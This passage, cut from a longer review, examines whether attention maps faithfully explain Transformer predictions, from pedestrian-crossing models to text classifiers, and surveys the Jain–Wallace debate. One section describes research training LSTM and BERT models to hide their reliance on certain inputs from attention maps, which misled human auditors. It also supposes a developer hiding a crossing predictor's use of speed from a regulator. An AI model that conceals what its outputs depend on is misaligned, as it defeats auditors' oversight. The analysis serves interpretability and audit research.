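The F1 scores are probably not comparable with those in other papers. If I3D's F1 of 0.82 were for crossing alone, its accuracy of 0.81 would mean that correctly predicted crossings made up about 43% of the test samples. A much smaller share of PIE's pedestrians cross in front of the car, so the F1 is more likely an average of the scores for crossing and not crossing.

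These models are also weak. With the wide crop, ViViT's AUC was only 0.66, and the box-only Transformer was clearly more accurate on the same dataset. Most pedestrians in PIE don't cross, so a correct prediction from a model with 0.80 accuracy is only modest evidence that it found a useful cue in that video.

The models made different mistakes. With the tight crop, all four were wrong together on only 7% of the samples, and three quarters of those were people who did not cross. Many of these images were blurred or partly blocked, or showed people who were not interacting with the car. When I3D and Inception-Trans both failed, ViViT was still right 39.3% of the time. ViViT also got some scenes right with the wide crop but wrong with the tight one, including crosswalks and places where vehicles often turn. This evidence, which does not depend on attention maps, suggests that the surroundings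 sometimes helped.

### What the ViViT maps showed

With the tight crop, the maps for correct predictions highlighted the pedestrian's head and legs, and the highlighted areas moved with the person. For some wrong predictions, the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image instead of the person, but for others they still highlighted the person.

The wide crop produced a different pattern. Some maps for correct predictions traced the lines of a crosswalk or intersection, although the model had no labels for them. But in almost all cases the maps did not highlight the relevant pedestrian, even when the prediction was right. Many highlighted the road instead, and others the sky, buildings or the car itself. Bright areas tended to get more weight. Achaji and colleagues found this puzzling, since the weather in PIE is always clear and neither the colour of the sky nor the shape of a building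 should affect whether someone crosses.

They drew several conclusions from these maps, some of them tentatively. The maps fit other explanations as well:

| What the maps showed | What Achaji and colleagues inferred | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tight crop: weight on the head and legs | The model uses cues that people also use | The crop contains little besides the person, so most maps would fall on the body |
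| Tight crop: highlighted areas move with the person | The model can recognise actions over time | A model that located the legs in each frame separately would produce the same movement |
| Wide crop: weight on the road, little on the pedestrian | The model may rely on surroundings alone, and PIE may be biased towards them | Most pedestrians don't cross, so a model can often be right without a useful cue |
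| Wide crop: weight on the sky, buildings and bright areas | The model may have learned poor features from a small dataset | Background tokens can collect attention without affecting the prediction much |

The suggestion about PIE matters most to other researchers because, if a crosswalk in view were enough to predict a crossing, high scores on PIE would be weak evidence of how well a model interprets pedestrians' behavior. A direct test would be to paint over the pedestrian in the wide crop, leave the street visible, and measure how much accuracy falls. Achaji and colleagues did not run this test, and attention maps cannot replace it.

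The two crops that Achaji and colleagues used amount to a rough removal test, and its result doesn't clearly support the maps. Removing most of the surroundings left ViViT's accuracy at 0.80 and raised its AUC from 0.66 to 0.69, so ViViT did not need the surroundings to reach that accuracy. But the researchers trained a separate model for each crop, so the wide-crop model could still have depended on the street. The wide crop also shrinks the pedestrian, which makes posture harder to see, and, as the researchers note, it looks less like the Kinetics videos on which ViViT first trained.

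The maps in the paper are selected examples. Achaji and colleagues use the phrase "almost all cases" but don't report how often the maps highlighted the pedestrian, the road or the sky, or compare this with chance. They also didn't check the maps by masking parts of the image. A simple check would have been to replace the sky with plain grey and see whether the predicted probability of crossing changed.

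Without that check, it is inconsistent to be reassured by the tight-crop maps and dismiss the wide-crop ones, because rollout produced both from the same kind of model. If its maps are faithful, the wide-crop model relied on irrelevant scenery and should not be used in a car. If they aren't, the maps highlighting heads and legs are no evidence that the tight-crop model uses body language. Achaji and colleagues call the tight-crop maps encouraging because they match what people look at, which is a judgement of plausibility. Their broader warning that it is risky to trust a model on good scores alone holds in both cases.

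### How papers from 2025 and 2026 use attention

Most recent papers on pedestrian Transformers use attention to improve predictions but rarely, if ever, display the attention weights. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* displays them in a 4 by 4 heat map, which shows how much weight each of the model's four tokens gives to the others. Each token summarises one group of features: the pedestrian's gaze and hesitation, their position, the traffic situation, and interactions between these.

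In one scene, a woman uses a marked crosswalk in the rain while the car is stopped. All 16 attention weights lie between 0.23 and 0.28, and equal attention would make each one 0.25. The researchers interpret this as "routine, geometry-driven reasoning". In three harder scenes, they interpret weights of about 0.26, for example as a sign that the model compensates for a partly hidden pedestrian by drawing on the situation and interactions. They acknowledge that the weights are generally diffuse but maintain that small deviations are informative. This claim is hard to accept based on single scenes. The researchers average the model's scores over five training runs but don't report how much the maps vary between runs, so a shift from 0.25 to 0.26 might disappear if they trained the model again.

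The clearest deviation in these maps occurs in a crowded scene with 12 vehicles and 4 pedestrians, where the weights on the gaze and hesitation token rise to between 0.32 and 0.34. This deviation is also the hardest to explain, because the model obtains those features from written descriptions of the pedestrian, and this scene had none. The most heavily weighted token may therefore have contained little information about the pedestrian.

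The same paper includes an experiment that removes each group of features in turn. Without the traffic situation, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Without the interaction features, F1 stayed at 0.90 and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.89, although several of the heat maps show more attention to interactions. The experiment used the first version of the PSI dataset and the maps come from the second, so it isn't a proper test of the maps. But it shows that features with equal-looking weights can differ greatly in importance. The displayed weights also come from a layer that follows a full Transformer encoder, so each token may already contain information from all four groups. The researchers did not apply rollout, which is designed to correct for this kind of mixing.

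Li and colleagues also display attention, both for single scenes and across whole test sets, and interpret each input's share as its importance.

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* describes a feature meant for interpretation but shows no maps. Its model, ADAPT, combines three streams: the pedestrian's immediate surroundings, the wider scene, and motion. Each stream may draw on only two of the three, and the model records these choices "for attention visualization and interpretability analysis". A stream with a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing at that step, so a zero looks easier to interpret than a weight of 0.25. However, ADAPT blends the two visual streams in an earlier step, so dropping the wider scene would still leave some of its content in the other visual stream.

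Other papers evaluate attention only by its effect on the scores. Li and Müller (2025), in *ACIT*, replaced the attention between their three groups of features with simple addition, and accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.66 on JAAD-beh and from 0.89 to 0.86 on JAAD-all. They explain that attention lets the network concentrate on the most important information. The result shows that the attention layer is useful, but not that a high weight marks an important input. Their example images show predictions but no attention maps.

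Landry and Akhloufi tried combining the trajectory and image branches of the original TrajFusionNet with an attention layer, which would have given each branch a visible weight. Accuracy stayed at 0.92 on PIE but fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on JAAD-beh, so they kept ordinary dense layers. They explain the model's errors from the video. In one case, the car was turning, which made a person walking along the roadside appear to move across the image like someone crossing. This explanation is a reasonable guess, and an engineer could test it by changing the box coordinates and running the model again.

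Their 2026 successor, TrajFusionNet+, has attention weights that would be unusually easy to label, because one branch represents the scene as 15 tokens for named things, such as the pedestrian, the nearest point of the sidewalk and the largest vehicle, and for the links between them. Landry and Akhloufi don't display these weights. Removing the whole branch lowered F1 on PIE only from 0.87 to 0.86, so even a faithful map of its attention would explain very little of the model's behaviour.

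None of these papers tests an attention map by masking the inputs it highlights and measuring the effect on the prediction. The closest work on the same video is *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), which examines models that find pedestrians in an image but don't predict what they will do. Its heat maps come from changing the input and recording how the output responds, rather than from attention. Using one detector and one procedure, the study found that the maps' faithfulness differed between PIE and JAAD, even after controlling for how strongly the detector responded. If the same is true of attention maps, a crossing predictor whose maps passed a masking test on PIE's Toronto footage would need another test before anyone relied on its maps elsewhere.

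## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

In most of the models researchers have tested, attention weights agree only loosely with other measures of importance. The agreement is closest in very simple networks, where each weight applies to a single input that hasn't been mixed with others. The first tests, in 2019, used language models that were recurrent networks with a layer of attention on top. Language researchers have since largely abandoned that design, but PCPA, the recurrent pedestrian predictor, still works in much the same way.

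### Correlations in recurrent models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with measures of feature importance. They trained models on twelve datasets. For seven, the models chose between two labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hockey or baseball for a newsgroup post. For four, they answered questions about a text. For the remaining one, they classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

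Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards and produces one hidden state per word. A final layer turns the attention-weighted sum of these states into a prediction. They compared each word's attention weight with two other scores. The first was the gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, which measures how much the output probabilities change when the word is removed.

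They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of words and checks whether two measures put the pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs on which the measures agree and *D* the number on which they disagree. A text of five words has ten pairs, so agreement on seven of them gives a tau of (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

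These are the averages for some of the datasets, with a range where the result differed between classes:

| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
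| MIMIC (diabetes in hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 (questions that need two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI (relation between two sentences) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A tau of 0.40 means that, of two words picked at random from a sentence, the one with more attention also has the larger gradient about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the newsgroup posts, the figure is only about 55%, although the LSTM classified those posts well, with an F1 of 0.94.

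Statistical significance is a poor measure of how strong the agreement is. On a second set of hospital records, averaging 2,188 words each, a tau of about 0.42 was significant for every record. On SST, where sentences average 19 words, nearly the same tau was significant for only 59% of sentences. A pedestrian sample has 16 frames, and with that many inputs tau must reach nearly 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

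Jain and Wallace computed these figures with additive attention, which scores each hidden state with a small neural network. They got broadly similar results with the scaled dot product that Transformers use. In a separate experiment, they replaced the learned weights with very different ones to see whether the predictions changed.

### Why the encoder matters

The averaging model in the last column has the same kind of attention layer but no LSTM. It passes each word's vector through a small layer separately, so no word's representation contains information from its neighbours. It classified texts about as well as the LSTM but was markedly worse at answering questions, so the 0.84 on bAbI 2 comes from a model that does the task poorly.

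Some of the agreement in the averaging model follows from its design. Before the last step, which turns a score into a probability, its output is

$$s=\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where *h*ₜ depends only on word *t* and θ contains the final layer's weights. If the attention weights stay fixed, a small change in word *t* changes *s* by αₜ (θ · Δ*h*ₜ). The gradient is then the attention weight multiplied by a factor for that word, so the two will tend to correlate unless the factors vary a great deal. In the LSTM, the same change affects the hidden states at every position, and *s* changes by the sum of αₖ (θ · Δ*h*ₖ) over all positions *k*. The weight at the word's own position is only one of many that matter.

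When an LSTM reads "the film was not good", its hidden state at "good" may already contain information about "not". A large attention weight at that position could reflect either word or both, but a heat map would highlight only "good".

Jain and Wallace suggest that this mixing causes the LSTM's low scores. The averaging model's tau with leave-one-out was also higher than the LSTM's, by about 0.375 on average, so holding attention fixed in the gradient calculation does not fully explain the gap. PCPA and the upper layers of a Transformer also involve this mixing, so the averaging model's results can't be assumed to hold for them.

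### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the attention weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words those states represent. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

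They trained classifiers to predict the topic of questions from Yahoo Answers and the rating of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. In some models, the attention layer under test weighted whole sentences. In the recurrent versions of these models, removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the predicted class. The class changed for about 9% of the Yahoo questions, 14% of the IMDB reviews and 10% of the Amazon and Yelp reviews, although a typical document had only 4 to 16 sentences.

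Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic. The frames of a pedestrian clip are nearly identical, so their attention weights should be interpreted with the same caution.

Their second test allows for redundancy by removing items in order of attention, highest first, until the decision flips. With a good ranking, the decision should flip after few removals. For comparison, they ranked items at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

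Removing text in order of attention often flipped the model's decision sooner than removing it in random order, but generally later than removing it in order of gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. When recurrent models attended to individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the text, including many words with tiny weights, to flip the decision.

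Attention was better than the gradient at finding a single decisive item. In 14 of 24 models, removing the item ranked highest by attention flipped more decisions than removing the item ranked highest by gradient. Multiplying attention by the gradient worked better than attention alone in all 24 models, so an engineer who already has the attention weights could improve on them with one gradient calculation.

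The results also depended on the encoder. Decisions flipped much sooner with a convolution that mixed each word only with its close neighbours than with a recurrent encoder. They flipped sooner still with no encoder, and attention then did about as well as the gradient or better. But random removals also flipped those decisions more easily, so part of the improvement came from less stable predictions.

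Later work on classifiers mostly supports these findings. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports that an ordinary LSTM's prediction also changed only after many of the highest-attention items were removed, except in question answering, where removing a few was enough. Making the LSTM's hidden states less similar to one another brought its attention weights closer to other measures of importance.

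In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted words from the input of classifiers built on five encoders, including the Transformer BERT. Averaged over encoders and datasets, deleting the most attended word changed 8.4% of decisions with additive attention and 5.4% with dot-product attention. These figures rose to 11.7% and 8.2% when the word was chosen by attention times gradient. But the weights came from an extra attention layer on top of each encoder, so even the BERT experiments did not test a Transformer's own attention.

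### Are gradients a fair yardstick?

A low correlation with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are a reasonable measure of importance. Jain and Wallace don't present gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they admit that nobody can say objectively how high the correlation should be. If those two measures also disagreed with each other, attention's low correlation with them would be weak evidence against it.

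In Jain and Wallace's tests on an LSTM, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than attention weights agreed with either. On average, Kendall's tau between gradients and leave-one-out scores was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out scores, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. The SNLI dataset was the only exception.

A second objection is that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking is nearly arbitrary, and this noise lowers tau. The same comparison helps answer this objection, because the noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and the agreement in the averaging model. Jain and Wallace did not rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

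Their reply is good but incomplete. Gradients and leave-one-out both change one word at a time, so they can agree with each other and still both miss words that matter only in combination. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) also describes two later studies by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among explanation methods in general. They concluded that agreement between methods is no test of quality unless the right answer is known. By the same reasoning, a high correlation with other methods would not show that attention is a good explanation.

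Leave-one-out is more directly relevant, though. Importance has other meanings too, but if people take a bright word on a heat map to mean that the prediction would change without it, leave-one-out can check whether that is true.

### What can be proved for one layer

Lopardo and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They studied a text classifier with a single attention layer, in which a classification token attends to the words and a linear layer turns the result into a score. Positive scores mean one class and negative scores the other. For one head, the gradient of the score *f* with respect to the vector *e*ₜ of word *t* is

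$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{T}w+\frac{w^{T}(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^{T}q\right]$$

Here *v*ₜ is the word's value vector, *v̄* is the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors, and *q* is the classification token's query. The matrices *W*ᵥ and *W*ₖ produce the values and keys, and *w* contains the weights of the final layer. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the word contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the words get, which Jain and Wallace excluded by holding attention fixed.

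The attention weight αₜ multiplies the whole expression, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate in simple models. But the term in brackets also depends on the values and the final layer, and the attention weight contains no information about either.

They derived a similar result for LIME, a method that hides random sets of words behind an "unknown word" marker and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Each word's coefficient in that formula serves as its importance. For a long text and one head, the coefficient is approximately

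$$\beta_t\approx\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,w^{T}v_t-\alpha'_t\,w^{T}v'_t\right)$$

where α′ₜ and *v*′ₜ are the attention weight and value that the marker would have in the same position.

Suppose the marker contributes nothing. One word has an attention weight of 0.6 and a *w*ᵀ*v* of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a *w*ᵀ*v* of −2. Their LIME coefficients are 0.09 and −0.30. The second word would be nearly dark on an attention map because it gets only a sixth of the first word's attention, but its effect is more than three times as large and in the opposite direction.

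In a film review example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method they tried gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

These formulas hold for one layer without residual connections or feed-forward networks, and the LIME result also assumes that no word occurs twice. For a six-layer classifier, Lopardo and colleagues could only measure the relationship. They found a correlation of 0.67 between first-layer attention and the size of the LIME coefficients. They consider this significant, but it comes from a single review.

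### Tests on full Transformers since 2025

The 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest as descriptions of language models, but they still shape the debate. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a survey of Transformer failures, treats Jain and Wallace's critique as pivotal and notes that engineers still widely use attention maps for debugging. Newer tests must handle hundreds of heads instead of one attention layer, and their results are more favourable to attention in one respect.

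In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They repeatedly hid about half of the text from each model, choosing words or sentences at random, and measured how the probability of the model's original response changed. A good importance score should predict which removals lower that probability the most.

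Averaging the attention of all heads was unreliable and did quite poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-Mini. The researchers then learned a coefficient for each head from removal experiments on other texts. The weighted combination predicted the effects of removal consistently better than gradients did, and about as accurately as a method that repeats many removals for every new response.

One of their examples shows why averaging over heads can fail. Phi-3.5-Mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, using a report of an American football game. One head gave high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated parts of the report. The average over all heads put the most weight on a seemingly arbitrary word.

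This result changes the 2019 conclusion. A Transformer's attention weights can be enough to predict the effect of removing an input, but someone has to remove inputs first to learn which heads to rely on. The need for that step undermines the argument that attention can be used without a second method.

The method need not take much computing time for a small model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs. The box-only pedestrian Transformer, at 1.63 milliseconds per prediction, would finish that many in less than two minutes. It is unclear whether the method would work on frames that are nearly identical to one another.

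*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the researchers use 1,152 attention values per image region to predict the effect of removing that region. They collect these values only from cases where the model answered correctly. An engineer investigating a wrong prediction by a car's model would first need evidence that the method also works on errors.

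Attention rollout, the method used to make the pedestrian maps, did less well when tested. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* trained Transformers with 3 to 20 layers to estimate people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. It compared rollout's ranking of the measurements with one from a gradient-based approximation to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs.

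On average, the two rankings shared 50% to 78% of their top six measurements, depending on the model's depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance. But across all 72 measurements, their rank correlation was close to zero. Rollout's rankings were fairly stable between training runs, with correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80, so instability alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

This fits the possibility Jain and Wallace left open that attention might agree with other measures only on the most important inputs. The researchers call the comparison exploratory. It covers one group of patients and three training runs per depth, and the overlap depends on the choice of six. On a synthetic dataset with 18 inputs, they found moderate agreement across the whole ranking at several depths.

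If the same pattern holds for video, the few brightest patches of a rollout map would be more trustworthy than the rest of the map. That would make it harder to dismiss the roads and skies that ViViT's maps highlighted in the wide crop.

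## If different weights give the same prediction, what does attention explain?

Attention weights describe how a model combined its inputs, but a high weight doesn't prove that an input was responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that many language classifiers would have given almost the same output with very different weights. Other researchers mostly accept this finding but disagree about whether attention can still be an explanation. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an explanation is for.

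### The argument from alternative weights

Besides comparing attention with other measures of importance, Jain and Wallace asked what would have happened if the model had attended to different words. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People take an attention map to mean that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction.
2. If those words were responsible, moving the attention to very different words should change the prediction.
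3. In many cases, moving the attention barely changes the prediction.
4. Therefore, the map does not show which words were responsible.

Jain and Wallace use the example of a negative film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". An LSTM with attention gave the review a score of 0.01, clearly negative, and its attention map highlighted "waste". They then found other weights that highlighted "was" and produced the same score. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score.

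They tested the argument in two ways, changing the attention weights but keeping the hidden states and the rest of the model fixed. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. They measured this change as total variation distance, which for two classes is the change in the probability of one class. For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Many other texts also had a small median change, even when one word had a very high weight.

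In the adversarial test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_t\alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t\beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

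Identical weights give 0, and weights that fall on entirely different words give the maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 compared with 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose difference from the original weights was close to the maximum.

The main exception was a model that predicted from hospital records whether a patient had diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few words in those records are almost enough to diagnose diabetes.

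### Why the output often stays the same

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain this result for recurrent models. The model's score is an attention-weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would give alone. If three hidden states have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, the final probability is between 0.009 and 0.011 whatever the attention weights are. In a sentence that Tutek and Šnajder plotted, most hidden states, including those at neutral words, gave nearly the same probability alone as the whole model did.

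This explanation exposes a gap in Jain and Wallace's argument, because a word can still affect the prediction after attention is moved away from it. The hidden state at "was" may be negative only because "waste" appears later in the review, so deleting "waste" could change the prediction even though moving the attention did not. The experiments show that the weights had little influence on the output, but the highlighted word may still have influenced it.

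Tutek and Šnajder also trained models with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On IMDB film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 0.13 in an ordinary model and by 0.43 in the penalised one, although the two performed about equally well before shuffling (0.88 and 0.87). Adding layers to the ordinary LSTM reduced the drop from 0.13 with one layer to 0.04 with two and 0.01 with three, though Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive.

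In pedestrian clips, it is probably easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction. If the recurrent model PCPA computes similar hidden states for nearly identical frames, shuffling the weights among those frames will hardly change the output. This would show that the frames are interchangeable, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model made its prediction without using the video.

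### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance. But they rejected the argument based on alternative weights for two reasons.

They first object that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and that it learned to do so together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and never showed that a trained model would produce them. The classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 tokens to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Jain and Wallace concede that the model's own attention layer might assign their alternatives a low probability.

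Their other objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. In their words, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Suppose that either walking fast or stepping off the curb is enough for a model to predict that a pedestrian will cross. An attention map that highlighted only the feet at the curb would be incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility and argued that a model should then highlight all plausible explanations.

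The objection is sound, but it shows only that the existence of a second map doesn't refute attention as an explanation. It gives no reason to believe the first map. The curb is a good explanation in this example because we assumed that the model responds to it, and an attention weight alone can't establish that.

### Their four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that treat attention as part of a trained model. They applied them to LSTM classifiers on Jain and Wallace's datasets. The main F1 scores are:

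| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
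| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that gave every hidden state the same weight. F1 fell by 0.07 on Diabetes but by less than 0.01 on SST and two news datasets. They dropped the news datasets from later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same test would be useful for the crossing predictor whose heat maps were nearly uniform.

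Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed and compared the attention weights. The weights stayed similar on the SST dataset, but on the Diabetes dataset they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. It also weakens the case for using attention maps as explanations, because a map that changes with the seed is partly a result of chance in training.

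"Attention is not not Explanation" took an LSTM's attention weights and used them, unchanged, in a simple network that processes each word separately. These weights worked better than uniform weights or weights that the simple network learned itself, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter. However, on every dataset except Diabetes, the gain over the network's own weights was under 0.02. The LSTM had also read the whole text before setting its weights, so they may have carried some information about its prediction. And weights that help a second model don't necessarily show what the first model's prediction depended on.

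**Trained adversaries.** They trained a second LSTM to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. It minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the predictions of the adversary *a* and the original *b*, KL is a measure of how far the adversary's attention differs from the original's, and a larger λ rewards more different attention. Adversaries with an average divergence between 0.40 and 0.52 performed about as well as the original models. On Diabetes, pushing the divergence to 0.65 lowered F1 to 0.69. On IMDB, a divergence of 0.62 left F1 at 0.905.

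Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that searching text by text had exaggerated how easily attention can change, and that weights from their more extreme adversaries were usually poor guides for the simple network (last row of the table). Anemia was an exception. But the IMDB result supports Jain and Wallace on the central point, because this adversary is a complete trained model that computes its own weights. This removes the objection that nobody had shown such a model could exist.

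The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that alternative weights should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention for people who want a weaker kind of explanation.

### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. They chose tasks that a model can't do as well without those words, so they had independent evidence that the models still depended on the words.

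Their method adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$R=-\lambda\log(1-m)$$

where *m* is the total attention on the forbidden words. With λ set to 1, the penalty is 4.6 when those words get 99% of the attention, 0.69 when they get half, and nearly zero when they get 0.1%.

In one task, the models read short biographies and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a useful clue, and then penalised attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." In another task, the models classified film reviews that had an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia attached, and the whole review was forbidden. With λ at 0.1, the results included:

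| Task | Model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Accuracy, ordinary → penalised | Attention on the forbidden words, ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 50.3% → 0.08% |
| Surgeon or physician | BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 13.9% → 0.01% |
| Gender from pronouns | BERT | 72.8% | 100% → 99.9% | 80.8% → under 0.001% |
| Film review | LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 77.7% → 0.04% |
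| Film review | BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 59.0% → under 0.01% |

The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on the film reviews, but BERT did not. The BERT experiments are particularly relevant to pedestrian predictors because they changed the attention in a Transformer, although the researchers also blocked the forbidden words and the other words from exchanging information directly. The BERT figures in the table are averages over attention heads. Penalising the highest attention in any head worked about as well, so checking each head separately would not have revealed that the model still relied on the forbidden words.

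Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that models used information from forbidden words despite giving them little attention. In the LSTM, the information moved into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still identified gender with more than 99% accuracy. A model with no encoder could not move information this way and instead made the vectors of the forbidden words much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on the original vector. In the same test, this model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

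They found the same problem in a task where the correct explanation is known. The model had to swap neighbouring words in a sequence, so each output word depended on a single input word. After training with a stronger penalty, it got 99.8% of the words right with only 0.03% of its attention on the words it needed.

The researchers also showed attention maps from the biography models to three graduate students. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the hidden attention, they judged that it had influenced none, although both models relied on gender.

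These results are a strong argument against accepting attention maps as evidence in a safety audit. A developer could train a crossing predictor to give almost no attention to vehicle speed while still relying on it. A regulator who looked only at the maps would miss this reliance, but could detect it by also testing the model with shuffled speed readings.

Training in these experiments specifically rewarded attention that hid which inputs the models used, so the results don't show that attention in ordinary models hides this too. But ordinary training rewards correct predictions, not attention that matches what the predictions depend on. It could still produce an accurate attention map as a by-product, but someone would have to check.

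### What counts as an explanation?

How much of the criticism matters depends on which of three things people mean by an explanation.

Attention weights describe a step inside the model, which is what some people want from an explanation, and none of the experiments above count against this use. Wiegreffe and Pinter call it partial transparency, because the weights show how the model combined its hidden states. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention on these grounds in a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. But the paper also tests whether the predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed, which is better evidence of what the predictions depend on than the weights themselves.

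Others want a plausible explanation. They can accept that different weights give the same prediction, because one decision can have several sensible explanations. People are then the right judges of an attention map, but they can't tell when it is misleading. The graduate students rated the trustworthiness of the hidden attention at 2.67 out of 4, only slightly below the 3.00 they gave ordinary attention.

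In a car, the most important sense of "explanation" is a faithful account of what the prediction depended on. Jain and Wallace's conclusion holds in a weaker form for this sense. An attention map alone doesn't establish which input was responsible for the prediction, but their experiments don't show that the highlighted input was the wrong one.

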